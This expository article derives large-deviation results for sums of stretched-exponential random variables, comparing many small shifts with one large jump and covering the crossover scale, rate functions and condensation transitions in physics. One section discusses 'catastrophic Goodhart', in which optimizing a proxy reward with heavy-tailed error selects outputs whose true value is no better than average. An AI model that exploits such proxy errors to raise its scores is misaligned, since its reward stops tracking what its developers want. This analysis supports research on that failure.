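# Large sums of stretched-exponential variables: many small deviations, one big jump, and what this means for optimized rewards

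## Sums, tails and what makes a total unusually large

Large deviation theory is the branch of probability theory that estimates how unlikely rare events are and describes how they come about. One of its oldest problems concerns a total with many independent parts, such as an insurer's claims over a year or the position of a randomly moving particle after many steps. Such a total is usually close to its mean. Occasionally it is far above, and one can then ask which parts are responsible.

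A total of many random parts can be unusually large because nearly all the parts are a little larger than usual (a *collective deviation*) or because one part is enormous and the rest are ordinary (a *single jump*). Which is likelier depends on how fast the probability of a large part falls as its size grows. For stretched exponentials, the family of distributions treated here, it also depends on how far the total exceeds its typical value. A collective deviation is likelier for smaller excesses and a single jump for larger ones. The change occurs at an excess of about n^{1/(2−α)}, where n is the number of parts and α describes their distribution.

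The *summands* X₁, …, Xₙ are independent and all have the same distribution, and Sₙ is their sum. Each has mean zero, so x can stand both for the value of the sum and for the amount by which it exceeds its mean. The *variance* σ² is the average squared distance of one summand from its mean, and its square root σ is the standard deviation. Variances of independent summands add up, so the sum has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n, which is the natural unit for measuring how far the sum is above its mean.

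### Tails and costs

The *tail* of a random variable X is the probability P(X ≥ x) at large x. A *stretched-exponential* tail has the form

P(X ≥ x) ≈ exp(−q·x^α), with q > 0 and 0 < α < 1.

At α = 1 this is an ordinary exponential. An exponent below 1 stretches the curve out, so large values are more common. Probabilists also call such variables Weibull-like or semiexponential. The term sub-Weibull means only that a variable's tail is no heavier than this.

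Probabilities this small are easier to handle as logarithms. The *surprisal* of an event is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A surprisal of 10 nats means a probability of e^{−10}, about 1 in 22,000. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their surprisals add.

Our running example is the density ¼·exp(−√|x|), which is symmetric around zero and has q = 1. It is the α = 1/2 case of the densities proportional to exp(−|x|^α) on the whole real line that Smith (2025) studies in *Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions in large deviations of sums*. Its variance is 120, so σ is about 11. Its kurtosis (the average fourth power of the deviation, divided by the squared variance) is 25.2, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, or bell curve. We will usually add n = 100 variables, which gives the sum a standard deviation of about 110.

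The exact tail of this example is P(X ≥ x) = ½(1 + √x)·exp(−√x), which is larger than exp(−√x) by a factor of ½(1 + √x). At x = 10,000 this factor is 50.5, and the negative log-probability is 96.1 nats, compared with 100 for the simpler formula. At x = 1,000,000 the factor is about 500, but the negative log-probabilities, 993.8 and 1,000 nats, differ by less than one per cent. As x grows, the ratio of the probabilities tends to infinity, while the ratio of their logarithms tends to 1. Two probabilities are *equal at logarithmic scale* when the ratio of their logarithms tends to 1, even if the probabilities themselves differ by a large factor. This is what ≈ means in the definition above, and *Large deviations at the transition for sums of Weibull-like random variables* (Brosset, Klein and colleagues, 2021) defines the class in the same sense. The stronger statement, that the ratio of the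 probabilities themselves tends to 1, is called *exact asymptotics*.

The table compares four symmetric distributions, each measured in its own standard deviations. The third is the running example. The power law has a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², so its tail probability falls like 1/x³.

| P(X > x) at x = | 2σ | 5σ | 10σ | 20σ | 50σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.023 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ |
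| Exponential (two-sided) | 0.030 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 9.8 × 10⁻³² |
| Stretched exponential, α = 1/2 | 0.026 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Power law | 0.020 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The four distributions are hard to tell apart at two standard deviations. At five, the stretched exponential has the highest tail probability, and the power law overtakes it only further out. The distributions differ more clearly in how fast the negative log of the tail probability grows. Going from 10σ to 20σ raises it from 53 to 204 nats for the Gaussian, about fourfold, and from 15 to 29 for the exponential, about twofold. For the stretched exponential it rises from 8.7 to 12.7, and far out each doubling of the distance multiplies it by √2. For the power law, each doubling adds about 2 nats, regardless of the starting distance.

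### All moments, but no moment generating function

The *moments* of X are the averages of its powers, E[X^m]. In the running example, the average of |X|^m is (2m + 1)!, which is finite for every m. Setting m = 2 gives the variance, 5! = 120. For the power law in the table, the third absolute moment is already infinite.

The *moment generating function* packs all the moments into one object, E[exp(λX)], as a function of the number λ. For a Gaussian it is finite everywhere. For the running example it is infinite at every λ > 0, and one line shows it:

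E[exp(λX)] ≥ ¼ ∫₀^∞ exp(λx − √x) dx = ∞, because λx eventually outgrows √x.

Making λ small only delays the exponent's growth. With λ = 0.01, the exponent is negative until x = 10,000 and then climbs without limit. The same argument works for any α below 1. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if E[exp(λX)] is infinite for every λ > 0, and *light-tailed* if it is finite for some λ > 0. Stretched exponentials are therefore heavy-tailed. *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* (Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel, 2026) places them immediately below the light-tailed case, because their tails fall faster than any inverse power of x but more slowly than any exponential.

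They also belong to a slightly narrower class, the *subexponential* distributions, which Cline and Hsing (2022) define formally in *Large Deviation Probabilities for Sums of Random Variables*. The central property of this class is that the sum of two independent copies exceeds a high level about twice as often as one copy does, because either copy can be the large one. For n copies the factor becomes n. *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2008) likewise attributes this factor to one big increment that makes the sum large and can occur at any of the n steps.

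When the exponent grows like √x, as in the running example, a large total is more likely to come from one large summand than from an even split, while the reverse is true for Gaussian summands. If two summands from the running example total 400 and one supplies everything, the exponents add up to √400 + √0 = 20 nats. If they share the total equally, the exponents add up to 2·√200, about 28.3 nats, so the even split has a density about 4,000 times lower. For two Gaussian summands with σ = 1 and a total of 10, the negative log-density of each value x is x²/2, up to a constant, so the uneven split comes to 50 nats and the even one to only 25. For an ordinary exponential, the negative log-density is proportional to x, up to a constant, so every split of a given total has the same density.

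With a hundred summands, this arithmetic is incomplete. To reach a total of 400, each summand needs to rise by only 4 on average, well under half its standard deviation. The far tail has little effect on the probability of such small shifts, so spreading the increase across many summands is again a plausible way to reach the total, even when the summands are heavy-tailed.

### Where the two standard theorems stop

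The *central limit theorem* covers ordinary fluctuations. If the summands have mean zero and finite variance σ², then for every fixed number z,

P(Sₙ > z·σ√n) → P(Z > z) as n → ∞,

where Z is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. In the running example with n = 100, the sum should therefore exceed 219, two of its standard deviations, in roughly 2.3% of cases. The catch is the word "fixed". The theorem controls a set number of standard deviations while n grows, and it gives no guarantee about the relative accuracy of the Gaussian formula when z grows along with n. That is exactly the range in which the switch from one route to the other occurs.

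Harald Cramér's theorem of 1938 covers variables with light tails on both sides, meaning that E[exp(λX)] is finite for all λ in some interval around zero. For a > 0, the probability P(Sₙ ≥ a·n) then equals exp(−n·I(a)) at logarithmic scale, where I(a) is the maximum of λa − ln E[exp(λX)] over λ. With a stretched-exponential upper tail, the expectation is infinite for every λ > 0, so the maximum is 0, at λ = 0, and the formula implies only that the probability falls more slowly than exponentially in n.

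The function I is an example of a *rate function*, which gives the leading term of the negative log-probability of a deviation after dividing by the right power of n. In Cramér's theorem that power is n itself. For stretched exponentials the power is different and depends on the size of the deviation.

### Who worked on the problem

Brosset and colleagues trace the subject to a 1929 result by Aleksandr Khinchin on sums of variables with two possible values. For decades after Cramér, researchers assumed his condition on the moment generating function. According to Cline and Hsing, serious study of heavy tails began in the 1960s with Yuri Linnik, Chris Heyde and two mathematicians named Nagaev.

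A. V. Nagaev studied the stretched exponential itself. *Local limit theorems taking into account large deviations* (Nagaev, 1968) treats the probability that a sum takes one particular value. The two-part paper *Integral limit theorems taking into account large deviations* (Nagaev, 1969) poses the problem in the form still used today. The summands have a density that behaves like exp(−|x|^α) for large |x|, and the problem is to find the probability that their sum exceeds x, for x beyond √n. The paper distinguishes five kinds of deviation, each with its own exact asymptotics. S. V. Nagaev extended the results in 1973 to tails in which the constant q may vary slowly with x, and he reviewed the field in *Large Deviations of Sums of Independent Random Variables* (Nagaev, 1979).

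Denisov and colleagues later developed a single theory of the single-jump range for all subexponential distributions. Brosset and colleagues worked at logarithmic scale, which is less exact but reduces the five kinds of deviation to three. They also obtained an explicit rate function for the middle kind, for which Nagaev's formulas had been hard to interpret. Gantert and colleagues have since extended the single-jump results to random vectors, where a deviation in k dimensions may need up to k large summands.

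Physicists arrived at the same sums by studying *condensation*, in which one element of a system holds a sizeable fraction of a quantity to which all the elements contribute. *Beyond the Big Jump* (Bassanoni and Hamdi, 2026) lists examples ranging from self-propelled particles to random matrices. *Singularity analysis for heavy-tailed random variables* (Ercolani, Jansen and Ueltschi, 2015) links the sums to the zero-range process, a model of particles hopping between sites. The collective deviation corresponds to an overfilled gas, and the single jump to a condensed phase in which one site holds the surplus.

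### Proxy scores and their errors

The question of which part is responsible for a large total also arises when people optimize an imperfect measure. Developers of AI systems often cannot measure the *true value* of an output, so they train or select on a *proxy score*, for instance the output of a model fitted to human ratings. The difference between the two is the *error*. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write this as U = V + X, with U for the proxy score, V for the true value and X for the error. The simplest way to optimize U is *best-of-N*: draw N candidates and keep the one with the highest score. (N counts candidates here, and n still counts summands.) Training instead shifts the whole distribution of outputs, from a base distribution Q to a new one P, and the *KL divergence* measures the size of the shift in nats:

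D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)·ln(P(y)/Q(y)), summed over all outputs y.

Developers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward during training, hoping to keep the system to outputs for which the proxy is still accurate.

The tail of the error matters because a very high score is an unusually large sum of the true value V and the error X. Suppose V and X are independent. If X is subexponential, as stretched-exponential errors are, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, an extreme score most likely comes from an ordinary V and an enormous X. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value among outputs scoring above a threshold then falls back to its average over all outputs as the threshold rises, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the tail of X instead falls faster than every exponential, in a suitably regular way, and V has no upper bound, the average true value among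 the selected outputs grows without limit. The independence assumption is restrictive, however, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice.

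## The cost of a collective deviation and the cost of a single jump

We compare the two routes to a total of x by their surprisal, which we call their *cost*. To leading order, a collective deviation has cost x²/(2nσ²) and a single jump has cost q·x^α. The variance therefore determines the first cost, and the upper tail determines the second.

### Many small shifts

For a sum to rise by x without any outlier, each summand has to rise by x/n on average. One way to get this is to reweight the distribution of a summand, multiplying the probability of each value y by a factor proportional to exp(λy) for some small λ. The mean then rises by about λσ², so λ = x/(nσ²) produces the right shift. The KL divergence of the reweighted distribution from the original is about λ²σ²/2, which equals (x/n)²/(2σ²). An event that is typical under the new distribution has a cost of roughly this divergence under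 the old one, and over n summands the total is

n·(x/n)²/(2σ²) = x²/(2nσ²).

In the running example with n = 100, a total of 548 is five standard deviations of the sum. If the summands share this deviation equally, each has to rise by 5.5, half of its own standard deviation, which lowers the log-probability by about 0.125 nats. For all hundred summands the reduction is 12.5 nats, the same as for Gaussian summands with the same variance.

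There is an obvious objection. The moment generating function is infinite, so the reweighted distribution does not exist. But the infinity comes entirely from values so large that a sample of n would almost never contain one, which suggests cutting them off. Bakhshizadeh, Maleki and de la Pena (2020), in *Sharp Concentration Results for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, give a short version of this argument. Pick a level L and let Y be the summand X with every value above L replaced by 0. If Sₙ ≥ x, then either the truncated sum also reaches x or some summand exceeds L. Since exp(λ(s − x)) ≥ 1 whenever s ≥ x, it follows for every λ > 0 that

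P(Sₙ ≥ x) ≤ exp(−λx)·E[exp(λY)]ⁿ + n·P(X > L).

The expectation is now finite, and its logarithm is at most cλ²/2, where

c = E[X²; X ≤ 0] + E[X²·exp(λX); 0 < X ≤ L].

The condition after each semicolon restricts the average to those values of X. Without the factor exp(λX), c would be at most the variance. Whether this factor makes c too large depends on the exact shape of the tail. If λ is at most βq·L^{α−1} for some β < 1, then λX ≤ βq·X^α for 0 < X ≤ L, because L^{α−1} ≤ X^{α−1} in that range. The factor exp(λX) therefore grows more slowly than the tail exp(−q·X^α) falls, and the average stays finite however large L becomes. As L grows, λ shrinks to zero and c tends to σ².

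With c ≈ σ², the best choice is again λ = x/(nσ²), which makes the first term of the bound about exp(−x²/(2nσ²)). If L = x, this λ stays within the ceiling βq·x^{α−1} as long as x^{2−α} ≤ βqσ²n. Under the same condition, q·x^α is more than twice x²/(2nσ²), so the term n·P(X > L) is much smaller than the first and the cut at L barely changes the bound.

This shows only that the cost is at least x²/(2nσ²). Brosset and colleagues prove both the upper and lower bounds by truncating at a much lower level, x^{1−α}. λX then stays bounded, so exp(λX) can be expanded to second order. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2024), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, also reweight a truncated distribution, and find that the leading cost is n times the KL divergence of the reweighted distribution from the original.

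All of this applies to large n. In the running example at x = 548, a cut at x^{1−α} would fall at 23, and a typical sample of 100 summands contains two or three above that. With the cut at x, c is still far above σ². The 12.5 nats are a leading-order cost, not a bound.

How heavy may the tail be before the Gaussian cost fails? *Lindeberg's method for moderate deviations and random summation* (2017) states a necessary and sufficient condition for mean-zero summands with finite variance. The Gaussian cost holds for all fixed multiples of x at once exactly when

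ln(n·P(|X| > x)) / (x²/n) → −∞.

The cost of one huge summand must exceed x²/n by a factor that grows without limit. An infinite moment generating function is not an obstacle in itself.

### One huge summand

Now let one summand supply the whole excess while the others behave as usual. Then

P(Sₙ ≥ x) ≥ P(X₁ ≥ x)·P(X₂ + … + Xₙ ≥ 0).

By the central limit theorem, the last factor is close to 1/2, so it adds only about ln 2 to the negative log-probability. The negative log-probability that the sum reaches x is therefore at most about q·x^α.

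Any of the n summands can be the large one. If p = P(X ≥ x), the probability that at least one summand reaches x is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about np when np is small. This lowers the cost by about ln n. In the range of interest, x exceeds √n, so x^α grows like a power of n, and ln n becomes negligible by comparison as n grows. At n = 100, though, ln n is 4.6 nats, which is worth including.

The other summands also don't have to add up to exactly zero. At ten standard deviations, x = 1,095 and the jump costs 33.1 nats. If the other summands contribute one standard deviation (110), a jump of 986 is enough and costs 31.4 nats. Such shifts are small relative to the total cost, but they matter for exact probabilities.

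What remains is to rule out a cheaper way of reaching x with every summand below x. The truncated bound does this too. Set L = x as before, but let x be so large that x/(nσ²) lies above the ceiling on λ. The best λ still available is the ceiling itself, βq·x^{α−1}, and the first term of the bound then has the exponent

−βq·x^α + nc·β²q²·x^{2α−2}/2.

The ratio of the second part to the first is of order n/x^{2−α}, so the second part is negligible once x is far above n^{1/(2−α)}. Letting β approach 1 then leaves a cost of q·x^α. The same inequality therefore gives the cost of a collective deviation when the ideal λ is below the ceiling and the cost of a single jump when it is above.

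The inequality is not sharp for intermediate x. With c = σ² and β = 1, the ideal λ reaches the ceiling at x = 524 in the running example, where the bound equals the collective cost, which is half the jump cost. At x = 832 the bound is only 21.6 nats, while a collective deviation alone or a single jump alone costs 28.8. Mixtures of the two account for part of that gap.

### Why one jump and not two

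Two large summands could share the excess, with sx coming from one and (1 − s)x from the other, for some s between 0 and 1. Since α < 1, s^α is larger than s and (1 − s)^α is larger than 1 − s. Adding the two inequalities and multiplying by q·x^α gives

q·(sx)^α + q·((1 − s)x)^α > q·x^α.

Two jumps always cost more than a single jump of the same total size, because y^α is concave and each further unit of a jump adds less to its cost than the one before. An even split has the highest cost, 2^{1−α} times that of a single jump. In the running example at ten standard deviations, it costs 46.8 nats instead of 33.1. There are 4,950 ways to choose two summands and 100 ways to choose one, but this offsets only 3.9 of the extra 13.7 nats.

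The same reasoning covers any number of jumps. If m summands must each reach some minimum and together supply a given total, the cost is lowest when all but one are at the minimum and the last supplies the rest. With the minimum at x^{1−α} and q = 1, Brosset and colleagues show that each of the m jumps adds at least a constant times x^{α(1−α)} to the cost. For large n this exceeds the gain of about ln n from the choice of which summand jumps, but the margin grows slowly, like x^{1/4} for α = 1/2.

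The formula q·y^α holds only in the far tail, so the argument doesn't extend to small shifts. By this formula, a hundred equal jumps adding up to 1,095 would cost 331 nats, but the collective route reaches the same total for 50. For small shifts the cost is y²/(2σ²), which is convex, so spreading the deviation over many summands lowers the total cost, whereas in the far tail the cost is concave and it is lower when one summand carries the deviation. Sums of stretched-exponential variables have two routes because each summand's cost has both kinds of region.

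For α > 1, the cost is also convex in the far region, and the inequality for two jumps reverses. An equal split among n summands then has the lowest possible cost, n·q·(x/n)^α = q·x^α/n^{α−1}. *Tail Asymptotics of Light-Tailed Weibull-Like Sums* (Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues, 2017) derives the constant q/n^{α−1} for fixed n and growing x. In that setting, every summand is of order x/n when the sum is large, and none dominates. For Gaussian summands, where α = 2 and q = 1/(2σ²), the formula gives x²/(2nσ²).

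### Where the costs meet

Setting the two costs equal gives

x²/(2nσ²) = q·x^α, so x = (2qσ²n)^{1/(2−α)}.

This gives the crossover scale n^{1/(2−α)}, which in the running example is 24,000^{2/3}, or about 832. That is 7.6 standard deviations of the sum. The table lists the costs, in nats, below and above this scale.

| Standard deviations of the sum | x | Rise per summand | Collective cost | Jump cost | Jump cost minus ln n |
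|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 329 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 18.1 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 548 | 5.5 | 12.5 | 23.4 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 767 | 7.7 | 24.5 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 1,095 | 11.0 | 50.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 |
| 20 | 2,191 | 21.9 | 200.0 | 46.8 | 42.2 |

At five standard deviations the collective deviation is favored by 11 nats, and at ten the single jump is favored by 17. The row for seven shows that the ln n term can decide which is favored when the two are close. Including that term lowers the deviation at which they are equal from 832 to about 735.

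The crossover also becomes rarer as n grows. Its distance from the mean, in standard deviations of the sum, grows like n^{α/(2(2−α))}, which is n^{1/6} for α = 1/2. At n = 100, the negative log-probability at the crossover is 28.8 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ at leading order. At n = 1,000,000, the crossover lies 35 standard deviations out, and the negative log-probability is 621 nats.

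### Heavier and lighter tails

Nothing in the comparison is special to stretched exponentials. For summands with variance 1, Denisov and colleagues suggest looking for the start of the single-jump range near the solution of

x² = −2n·ln(n·P(X > x)),

which is the equation of the two costs with the factor n included. They warn that this is a heuristic and that the true boundary is usually somewhat higher.

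For a power law with P(X > x) ≈ x^{−b} and b > 2, the jump costs only b·ln x − ln n. Near the crossover ln x is about half of ln n, so the cost is about (b/2 − 1)·ln n, and the two routes meet at

x² ≈ σ²(b − 2)·n·ln n,

the threshold that Berger and colleagues give. Here the factor n is part of the leading term, since without it b − 2 would become b. With b = 3, the formula puts the crossover at only 2.1 standard deviations for n = 100 and 3.7 for n = 1,000,000. If b is below 2 the variance is infinite, and every large deviation comes from a single jump.

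Lognormal summands fall between the two families. For them, the negative log-probability of a single jump of size x grows like (ln x)², and the crossover lies at a multiple of √n·ln n.

As α approaches 1, the crossover exponent 1/(2−α) also approaches 1, and the collective range covers almost all deviations below order n. But at moderate n the quadratic cost becomes a poor approximation, because it is accurate only when each summand shifts by a small amount. For a density proportional to exp(−|x|^{0.9}) and n = 100, equating the two costs puts the crossover at 19 standard deviations of the sum, which would require each summand to rise by 1.9 of its own standard deviations.

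At α = 1, every split of a given total is equally likely, so a single jump no longer has an advantage. If 100 nonnegative exponential summands have a known total, the largest contributes about 5% of it on average, however large the total is.

### Deviations proportional to n

The classical question in large deviation theory concerns the average of n summands: how likely is Sₙ/n to exceed a fixed number a > 0? The deviation is then x = a·n. Because 1/(2−α) is less than 1 for every α < 1, a·n eventually outgrows the crossover scale, and the jump cost applies:

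−ln P(Sₙ ≥ a·n) / n^α → q·a^α.

The power n^α is called the speed, and q·a^α is the rate function. Gantert, Ramanan and Rembart (2014), in *Large Deviations for Weighted Sums of Stretched Exponential Random Variables*, trace this result to Nagaev and extend it to sums whose summands have different nonnegative weights. The largest weight then matters because the summand with that weight needs the smallest jump to produce the deviation. If the weights average 1/n and the largest is 2/n, a jump half as large as with equal weights is enough, and the rate function falls by a factor of 2^α.

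In Cramér's theorem the rate function is convex, and here it is concave. A simple construction shows where the difference comes from. To get an average of (b + c)/2, let half the summands average b and the other half average c. With light tails the costs of the two halves are (n/2)·I(b) and (n/2)·I(c). The cheapest way of reaching the midpoint can cost no more than their sum, so I at the midpoint is at most the mean of I(b) and I(c), which is convexity. With stretched exponentials each half needs its own jump. The halves cost (n/2)^α·I(b) and (n/2)^α·I(c), and dividing by n^α leaves only

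I((b + c)/2) ≤ 2^{−α}·(I(b) + I(c)).

Splitting the sum into two halves that each deviate gives the bound I((a+b)/2) ≤ 2^{−α}(I(a) + I(b)) for the rate function I. This is too weak to force convexity, which requires a factor of 1/2, because 2^{−α} is larger than 1/2 when α < 1. A single jump is more likely to produce the whole deviation than two halves that each contribute, and the rate function is concave, like the summand's own tail exponent. Doubling the deviation a multiplies the rate function by 2^α, which is less than 2. For random vectors, Gantert and colleagues (2026) found that the rate function can be neither convex nor concave, even in simple examples.

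The result does not require the exponent to be an exact power of x. In *Large deviations of means of heavy-tailed random variables with finite moments*, Lehtomaa defines R(x) = −ln P(X > x) and assumes only that R(ax)/R(x) tends to a^α for every a > 0 and that the lower tail is light. The cost of an average above a, divided by R(n), then tends to a^α. For lognormal summands, R(ax)/R(x) tends to 1, so the leading cost does not depend on a. Lehtomaa also proves a partial converse, that under general conditions such a limit can exist for a substantial set of values of a only if R scales in this way.

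A single jump can take a very large n to become more likely than many small shifts. In the running example, ignoring the ln n term, the jump becomes the more likely way to reach an average of a once n exceeds 57,600/a³. For a = 11, about one standard deviation of a summand, 44 summands are enough. For a = 1, many small shifts remain more likely until n exceeds 57,600.

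## What happens at the crossover scale

When x is of order n^{1/(2−α)}, the log-probabilities of reaching x by a collective deviation and by a single jump are of the same order. The most likely way to reach x may then combine the two. One summand makes a jump of size z, and small shifts in the others supply the remaining x − z. The three theorems in Brosset and colleagues cover this case and the ranges of x just below and above it. They are summarized below, where a ≪ b means that a/b tends to 0 as n grows.

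- *Gaussian range.* If √n ≪ x ≪ n^{1/(2−α)}, then −ln P(Sₙ ≥ x) / (x²/n) → 1/(2σ²).
- *Maximal-jump range.* If x ≫ n^{1/(2−α)}, then −ln P(Sₙ ≥ x) / x^α → q, and the probability that the largest summand alone reaches x has the same limit.
- *Transition.* If x = C·n^{1/(2−α)} for a fixed C > 0, then −ln P(Sₙ ≥ x) / (x²/n) → J(C), where J(C) is the minimum of q(1−t)^α/C^{2−α} + t²/(2σ²) over all t between 0 and 1.

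In the last formula, t is the fraction of the excess that comes from small shifts, and 1 − t is the fraction that comes from the jump. The theorems require only a mean of zero, a stretched-exponential upper tail, and a finite absolute moment of some order above 2, so the lower tail can be as heavy as a power law's.

### Dividing the excess between one summand and the rest

Multiplying the expression for J(C) by x²/n and writing z for the jump size (1−t)x gives the cost of a combined deviation:

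cost(z) = q·z^α + (x − z)²/(2nσ²), for 0 ≤ z ≤ x.

The two terms add because the large summand is independent of the others. Their sum, cost(z), gives the exponent for a collective deviation at z = 0 and for a single jump at z = x. To get the probability of reaching x, we add up exp(−cost(z)) over all possible jump sizes z. For large n the exponents are large, so the term with the smallest cost(z) dominates the total.

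Smith rescales the problem to remove n. With x = y·n^{1/(2−α)} and z = s·n^{1/(2−α)}, the cost becomes

n^{α/(2−α)} · [q·s^α + (y − s)²/(2σ²)],

and the minimum of the bracket over s, as a function of y, is the rate function at the crossover scale.

If one summand makes a jump of size z, the others only need to add up to x − z. To leading order, this lowers their negative log-probability from x²/(2nσ²) to (x − z)²/(2nσ²), a reduction of z(2x − z)/(2nσ²), while the jump itself adds q·z^α. For small z the reduction is roughly proportional to z, and q·z^α is much larger because α < 1, so a small enough jump always raises the total, however large x is. But each further unit of z adds less to q·z^α than the one before, so a big jump can lower the total once x is large enough.

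At the smallest such x, some z satisfies two conditions. The price equals the saving, and a slight change in z makes no difference to the cost:

2nσ²·q·z^{α−1} = 2x − z,

nσ²·αq·z^{α−1} = x − z.

Dividing the lower equation by the upper one eliminates n, σ² and q and leaves α/2 = (x − z)/(2x − z), or

z/x = 2(1−α)/(2−α).

Substituting this back gives the critical jump size and the critical deviation:

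z_c = (2(1−α)·qσ²n)^{1/(2−α)}, x_c = (2−α)/(2(1−α)) · z_c.

Below x_c, the optimal jump size is zero, and the leading term of the negative log-probability is exactly x²/(2nσ²). This Gaussian formula holds all the way up to x_c, which is a constant multiple of n^{1/(2−α)}, and not only far below that scale. Immediately above x_c, the optimal jump accounts for a fraction 2(1−α)/(2−α) of the excess, so there is no deviation for which the optimal jump is small but positive.

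| α | Jump's share of the excess at x_c | x_c divided by the x at which the two separate costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The share depends only on α, approaching 1 as α falls to 0 and vanishing as α approaches 1. The last column shows the error from comparing only the pure routes. For α = 0.25 this comparison is nearly right, because the jump accounts for almost all of the deviation. For α = 0.9 a mixed deviation becomes the best option at about two thirds of the distance that the comparison gives.

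### The running example

With α = 1/2, q = 1 and nσ² = 12,000, the critical jump is 12,000^{2/3}, or about 524, and the critical deviation is 1.5 times that, or 786, which is 7.2 standard deviations of the sum. The negative log-probability there is 25.8 nats at leading order, a probability of about 1 in 150 billion. It would be 28.0 nats if a single jump produced the full 786, so leaving a third of the excess to the other summands lowers it by 2.3 nats.

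The table follows the best nonzero jump as x grows. Costs are in nats.

| x | Standard deviations of the sum | Collective cost | Best nonzero jump | Left to the other summands | Cost with that jump | Cost of a jump of size x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5.5 | 15.0 | none | – | – | 24.5 |
| 700 | 6.4 | 20.4 | 400 | 300 | 23.8 | 26.5 |
| 786 | 7.2 | 25.8 | 524 | 262 | 25.8 | 28.0 |
| 832 | 7.6 | 28.8 | 584 | 248 | 26.7 | 28.8 |
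| 1,095 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 894 | 201 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| 2,191 | 20.0 | 200.0 | 2,059 | 132 | 46.1 | 46.8 |

At x = 832, the two pure routes tie at 28.8 nats, but the mixture is already more likely by two nats. As x passes 786, the amount that the ordinary summands contribute drops from 786 to 262. It then keeps falling as the total rises, because the second condition above requires the last unit of the jump and the last unit of the collective shift to add the same number of nats. The last unit of the jump adds fewer nats as the jump grows, so the collective shift must shrink to match.

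Far above the transition the mixture hardly matters. Bassanoni and Hamdi expand the rate function there and find, in the original units,

cost ≈ q·x^α − ½·nσ²·(αq·x^{α−1})².

The subtracted term is the amount by which the small shifts reduce the negative log-probability. At 20 standard deviations it is 0.7 nats, which matches the table. An expansion for large x at a fixed number of summands gives the same two terms without using the Gaussian regime. This is a useful check on the minimization, which treats the total of the remaining summands as Gaussian.

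### A corner in the rate function

The rate function is a parabola below x_c and concave above it, with a corner at x_c. Below x_c its slope is x/(nσ²). Above x_c the slope is only (x − z)/(nσ²), where z is the most likely jump size. This size also changes with x, but it minimizes the negative log-probability, so a small change in it has no first-order effect. At x_c the slope therefore drops to α/(2−α) times its value just below. In the running example, raising the total by one standard deviation of the sum adds 7.2 nats at the slope just below x_c and 2.4 nats at the slope just above it.

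The corner appears only in the limit of infinite n. For any finite n, both kinds of deviation contribute to the probability, and the ratio of their contributions changes gradually near x_c. In the running example, it changes by a factor of e for every 23 units of x, at leading order. Consistent with this, Bassanoni and Hamdi's simulations with α = 1/2 show a smooth curve at n = 7 and n = 100.

Physicists call the corner in the rate function a *first-order phase transition*. In thermodynamics, a phase transition is a point where a system's free energy is not a smooth function of conditions such as temperature. Here the rate function plays the role of the free energy. *Condensation transition in the late-time position of a Run-and-Tumble particle* (2021) uses the standard classification, in which a transition has order k if the k-th derivative is discontinuous and all lower ones are continuous.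 The first derivative is discontinuous at the corner, so the transition is first-order, like the boiling of water. Water's density changes abruptly when it boils, and the big jump's share of the excess changes abruptly at the corner.

One example is a run-and-tumble particle, which moves in straight runs and picks a new velocity after each one. Gradenigo and Majumdar (2018), in *A First-Order Dynamical Transition in the displacement distribution*, studied such a particle under a constant driving force. They found a discontinuous first derivative and interpreted it as a change from a homogeneous "fluid" phase to a "condensed" phase in which a single long run dominates. Mori, Gradenigo and Majumdar (2021), in *First-order condensation transition in the position distribution of a run-and-tumble particle*, studied the particle without this force, using Gaussian velocities and exponentially distributed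 run times.

Neither the velocity nor the run time in that second model is heavy-tailed, but their product, the displacement in one run, is. In suitable units, a displacement r at velocity v needs a run time of r/v and has a negative log-probability of about v²/2 + r/v. This is smallest at v = r^{1/3}, where it equals 1.5·r^{2/3}, so the displacements have a stretched-exponential tail with α = 2/3. The crossover scale for N runs is then N^{3/4}, which is where Mori and colleagues found the corner. By the formula for the share, the longest run should suddenly account for half the displacement there. They found that the participation ratio, a measure of how concentrated a total is in a few of its parts, is also discontinuous at that scale.

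The same minimization describes how droplets form in a vapor. Biskup, Chayes and Kotecký's *On the formation/dissolution of equilibrium droplets* considers a vapor that contains more particles than its normal density allows. The background can absorb the excess, with a penalty quadratic in the amount absorbed, or some of the excess can condense into a droplet, with a penalty proportional to the droplet's surface. In d dimensions, the surface grows like the volume to the power 1 − 1/d, and this exponent takes the place of α. When a droplet first appears, it therefore contains a share 2/(d + 1) of the excess particles, which is two thirds in two dimensions, as in the running example, and half in three. Biskup and colleagues sketch a rigorous proof for the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of cells in which neighbouring particles attract each other.

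*Zero-range condensation at criticality* (Armendáriz, Grosskinsky and Loulakis, 2009) proves the corresponding statement for the zero-range process, the model of hopping particles mentioned earlier. Its occupation numbers are independent variables conditioned on their total. For stretched-exponential weights, the fullest site's share of the excess jumps from 0 to 2(1−α)/(2−α). For power-law weights it jumps from 0 to 1, which matches the formula's limit as α goes to 0.

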